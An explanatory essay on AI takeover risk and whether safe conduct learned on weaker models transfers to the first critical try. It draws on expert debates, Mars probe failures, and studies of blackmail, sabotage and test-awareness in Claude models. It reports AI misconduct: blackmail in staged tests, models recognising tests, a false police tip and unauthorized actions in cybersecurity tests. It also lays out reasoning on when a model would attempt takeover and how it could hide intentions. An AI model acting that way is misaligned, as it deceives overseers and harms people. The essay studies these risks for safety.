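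The reader who made the comparison with war also argued that a failed takeover might not lead people to prevent later ones for good. Suppose 20 AI systems in turn each make a single attempt with a 5% chance of success. Each is very likely to fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the developers learn enough from each failure to halve the next system's chances, that chance stays under 10%, however many systems try. Having only one try is therefore a serious handicap for an individual AI system, but it protects people in the long run only if they learn from the failures. They can't learn from an attempt that an AI system abandons before anyone notices it.

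## Can developers train safe conduct for a situation that must never occur in training?

An AI system could not practise taking over, and its developers have a similar problem in training it not to. If it took a real opportunity to seize power, they couldn't penalize it and start again. They can train it only where a failure does limited harm, so its restraint in the dangerous situation has to generalize from safer ones.

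Training in safe situations can make two very different models look the same. Suppose one model never tries to seize power, and another tries whenever it estimates its chance of success at above 90%. No opportunity in training offers more than a 5% chance. Both models decline every time and earn the same rewards, so the rewards don't push the second model towards the first. A developer can't tell from the logs which of the two models the training has produced.

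A model could learn something like the second rule without a long-term plan, from ordinary tasks in which breaking a rule earned points whenever the check missed the violation.

### Three claims about the first critical try

The *first critical try* is the first use of an AI system in which a failure would be too severe to allow another attempt. Arguments about it often run three claims together:

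1. There will be a first critical try.
2. Developers can learn nothing useful before it.
3. What they learn before it will not transfer well enough.

Yudkowsky made the first and third claims in 2022. He wrote that developers must get *alignment* (making an AI system's goals match what people intend) right on the first critical try, because a misaligned system at a dangerous level of intelligence would kill everyone. He set a low standard for success and would have accepted a powerful, useful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought the problem was difficult because people had to solve it soon and without retries, and that they could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

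Yudkowsky accepted that developers could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems first, but gave several reasons why it might not be enough:

- A more capable model has more options, so a problem that developers fixed in a weaker model can come back.
- Some problems appear late. One of them is a model deliberately looking better behaved than it is. If this begins about halfway through the order in which problems appear, half of the problems appear only after developers have lost a reliable view of the model.
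- Developers can deliberately create a late problem early, in a weaker model. This helps only if they foresee the problem, create it in the right form and find a solution that still works later.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted the first claim, rejected the second, and accused Yudkowsky of switching between them. Yudkowsky, in his 2026 essay on irretrievable failures, denied ever having made the second claim. Readers still disagree about whether his earlier writing suggested it, but neither side defends it now.

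The remaining disagreement is about how much transfers. Suppose a model's safety in the critical case depends on ten lessons developers learned from weaker models. If each lesson has an independent 99% chance of still being true, there is about a 90% chance that all ten are. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all ten are true drops to about 35%. In both cases, at least nine of the ten lessons would transfer on average.

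The first claim also needs some care, because having only one try is a serious problem when failure is also reasonably likely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in 2024 that a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since nobody can learn from drinking a deadly poison. This doesn't worry anyone, because bottled water almost never contains poison.

Carlsmith also asked when the first critical try would come. The usual answer is when a single AI system could take over the world if it chose to. Carlsmith thinks people might prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. But if that strength comes from other AI systems, a group of them might be able to take over by coordinating, or by seizing power at around the same time without coordinating. Developers might not know when they had reached the first critical try. If they got through it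 safely, they might face further critical tries with more powerful systems.

### Two space probes

In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with two American Mars probes. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on the surface for six years when its battery began to degrade. Nobody could go to Mars to repair it, but the engineers had prepared for unforeseen faults by building the lander to accept new software by radio. On November 11, 1982, they sent an update meant to stop the battery from discharging too far, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could not receive a correction. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but they never regained contact.

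The engineers could correct many kinds of mistakes over the radio link, but not one that broke the link itself. AI developers rely on retraining in the same way. They can correct a model's faults as long as they can see what it does and control the computers it runs on. If a fault leads the model to take that control from them, they can no longer correct that fault or any other.

Some readers objected that the Viking error was an ordinary software mistake that more careful work on Earth could have prevented. They are probably right, so Viking is a poor example of an unforeseeable problem, but it still illustrates how a mistake can disable the means of correcting it.

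Mars Observer is a better example of knowledge that did not transfer well enough. NASA launched the $813 million mission in September 1992. The probe went silent after 330 days in flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidizer vapor leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the propulsion system restarted for the arrival.

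NASA had experience from earlier probes, nearly exact knowledge of the relevant physics, and vacuum chambers for testing. That was enough to get the probe almost to Mars. But its tests on Earth had not reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity, and NASA lost the mission because of that one gap.

Yudkowsky argues that AI developers are in a worse position than NASA was with its space probes, because they understand the inside of a model far less well than NASA understood conditions in space. This is hard to dispute. He also thinks that a model changes more when it becomes able to take over than a probe's conditions change between a test chamber and space. That comparison is a judgment, because the two changes have no common scale.

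Two failures also don't tell us how often careful first attempts fail. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak (2025) makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors and spacecraft that worked. The Curiosity landing worked the first time, and so did the first Moon landing. Carlsmith explains the Moon landing's success by saying that engineers can first work in lower-stakes settings, if these are similar enough to the real one. AI developers disagree about whether they can find such settings.

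NASA was also able to try again after the explosion ended the mission. It put copies of most of Mars Observer's instruments on another probe, Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997 and worked there for nine years. An AI takeover, however, could leave nobody able to try again.

### Would there be enough warnings?

Christiano thinks developers can keep training a model as its abilities grow, so that its good behavior has to carry over only a small increase in ability each time, rather than one enormous jump. They can also study deception in advance, which answers part of Yudkowsky's argument about problems that appear late. If developers fail to solve deception, they have already lost, and the later problems hardly matter. Solving it would let them see the later problems and study those too.

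Christiano is less confident that companies will do the work. They can build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time. He also thinks an AI takeover could be abrupt and leave people little chance to resist. He therefore thinks the difficulty is more institutional than scientific.

Barak puts more weight on gradual progress. He describes developers releasing a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and learning from each one's failures before building the next. Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI to making a coworker the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be safe as the real dictator of a country. Barak replies that companies will promote AI systems in small steps, from something like an intern to a manager and beyond. He argues that for every step to look fine until the last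 one, the models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other things. He finds it more plausible that people would have many chances and miss them all.

One reply to Barak's post is that even gradual progress must eventually reach a point where people don't survive a failure. A model's behavior can also change suddenly even if its abilities grow smoothly. Suppose a model gains 10 points if a takeover succeeds and loses 90 if it fails. With a chance of success p, an attempt is worth 10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90, which is positive only if p is above 90%. The model's developers see no attempts as its chances rise from 10% to 80%, but it makes one when they reach 91%.

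The result is different if the model has less to lose. If its developers are about to replace it anyway, it might lose only 1 point by failing. An attempt is then worth making at any chance of success above about 9%, and most of these early attempts would fail and serve as warnings. Barak's expectation of many visible failures is therefore more plausible if models differ in their goals and circumstances or misjudge their chances, and less plausible if each model would wait for a more capable successor with the same goals.

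Another commenter on Barak's post worries that models may be able to hide bad intentions before they are able to take over. Suppose models can reliably hide bad intentions from ability level 10 onward and could take over at level 50. Developers would catch deceptive models only below level 10, but their methods would have to work on models at level 50. The models they caught might also be misleading examples, because they would be the ones that were bad at hiding.

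Warnings help only if developers correct the cause. One participant in the discussion describes a cycle in which companies notice a problem, find a technique that reduces but doesn't eliminate it, and release the model because it is now good enough to use. The remaining misconduct is harder to detect, and the companies move on to a more capable model.

### How far trained restraint has carried over

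Researchers have started to measure transfer directly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three tests that tempt a model to do something seriously wrong. In one, the model works for a fictional organization and learns that an employee who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. The other two give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

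The researchers first generated thousands of situations like the tests and trained the model to imitate about 10,000 responses, all of which resisted the temptation. The rate dropped only to 15%.

They then generated responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training the model on the responses. The new responses also resisted the temptation but more often explained why, and training on them worked much better.

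In a third approach, a user faces the dilemma instead of the model. The user might be able to achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model gives advice. This worked as well as the best training on test-like situations, with far less data. (A token in the table is a word or part of a word.)

| Examples used in training | Amount | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
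| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in test-like situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The result depended on the quality of the advice. A Claude model had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should act. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

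The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit, while training on test-like situations did not reduce misconduct in audits that differed from the training. A developer who trained only on test-like situations might stop the misconduct being measured without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

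In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail.

These results show that restraint can carry over from conversations to an agent that uses tools, but the agent was still in a fictional office and had no real power. *Broadening the training set for alignment* uses the example of a network trained to recognize forks to illustrate how much new cases can differ from the training examples. A new fork of a similar design, seen from a familiar angle, is only slightly different, but a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is very different. By this comparison, most tests are like the first fork, while training a chatbot and hoping that it will be safe running the world is like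 relying on the network to recognize the second.

Kutasov and colleagues also used the tests to help choose their methods. They tried many versions of the training data and describe this as one of the most important parts of the work. Developers can use a test score to see which version works, even if the test contributes no training examples. They would have no such score for a real opportunity to take over.

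Even a 1% rate would be far too high in the critical case. If 1,000 copies of a model each had an independent 1% chance of taking such an opportunity, at least one would almost certainly take it. The copies share a network, so their choices are probably not independent, but one fault could also affect them all at once.

#### Does it last?

Restraint also has to last through any later training. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning was aimed at making the model harmless, so it was not a hard test of whether the benefits would last through training for other purposes.

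OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result for midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on text and its later training as an assistant. Documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned in situations like those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after reasoning training. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents had described aligned or misaligned AI. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

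Some fixes carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The transfer to larger models is close to what Barak has in mind. But the agents worked on faults that existing benchmarks can measure, and Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

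Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods transferred and others barely did, and who could tell them apart only by testing.

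### When a model suspects a test

A test is good evidence about real situations only if the model would behave the same way in both. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first seemed to have reached 0% misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but it had noticed that they were tests. Its training may have contributed to this, because a model trained on thousands of staged temptations can learn to recognize them as well as resist them.

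Reinforcement learning in such tests can't easily distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it suspects a test, because both earn the same reward in every test they recognize.

Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

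Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model behaves well in all of them. By the rule of three, its misconduct rate is probably below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs, the developer can't be sure that those runs show how it acts when it believes the situation is real. The other 40 runs alone give an upper limit of 3/40, or 7.5%.

The 960 runs may still be useful, because a model that suspects a test can behave exactly as it would have otherwise. The developer could check this by comparing those runs with the 40 in which the model wrote down no suspicion, but 40 runs are too few to detect a rare difference. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the 40 without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

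More realistic tests reduce the problem, and developers can make tests of ordinary office work very realistic. Staging a convincing opportunity to take over the world is much harder, because developers would have to fool a model about how much power it had, and a model capable of taking over would presumably be good at detecting the deception.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs of suspicion or bad intentions, and Lindsey's team now prioritizes detecting misconduct that a model does not put into words. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a good enough theory of a model's thinking could help predict what it would do with real power. But they object that researchers can check such a theory only on models without that power, and would have to assume that it remained true as models became more capable.

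### A failure that left time to learn

Incidents outside staged tests give developers evidence about what a model does when its actions have real effects. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that nobody intended. Fortune reported that in one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

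This was a survivable failure that led to a change, as Christiano and Barak would hope. It also resembled the critical case in that a model took a harmful, unapproved action outside the company. But the false tip gave the model no power and did not weaken anyone's ability to correct the model. The two-month delay did little damage. If a model had used those two months to gain control of its developers' computers, the developers might have found out too late.

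Removing internet access also changed the model's surroundings more than the model. It prevents Claude from sending another false tip during an internal evaluation, but doesn't teach it to leave a police website alone when it has access.

Changing the model itself seems to be harder. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic blamed its own security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier reports on its models but had not yet removed them. It could keep working on them because the incidents had left it in control of the models.
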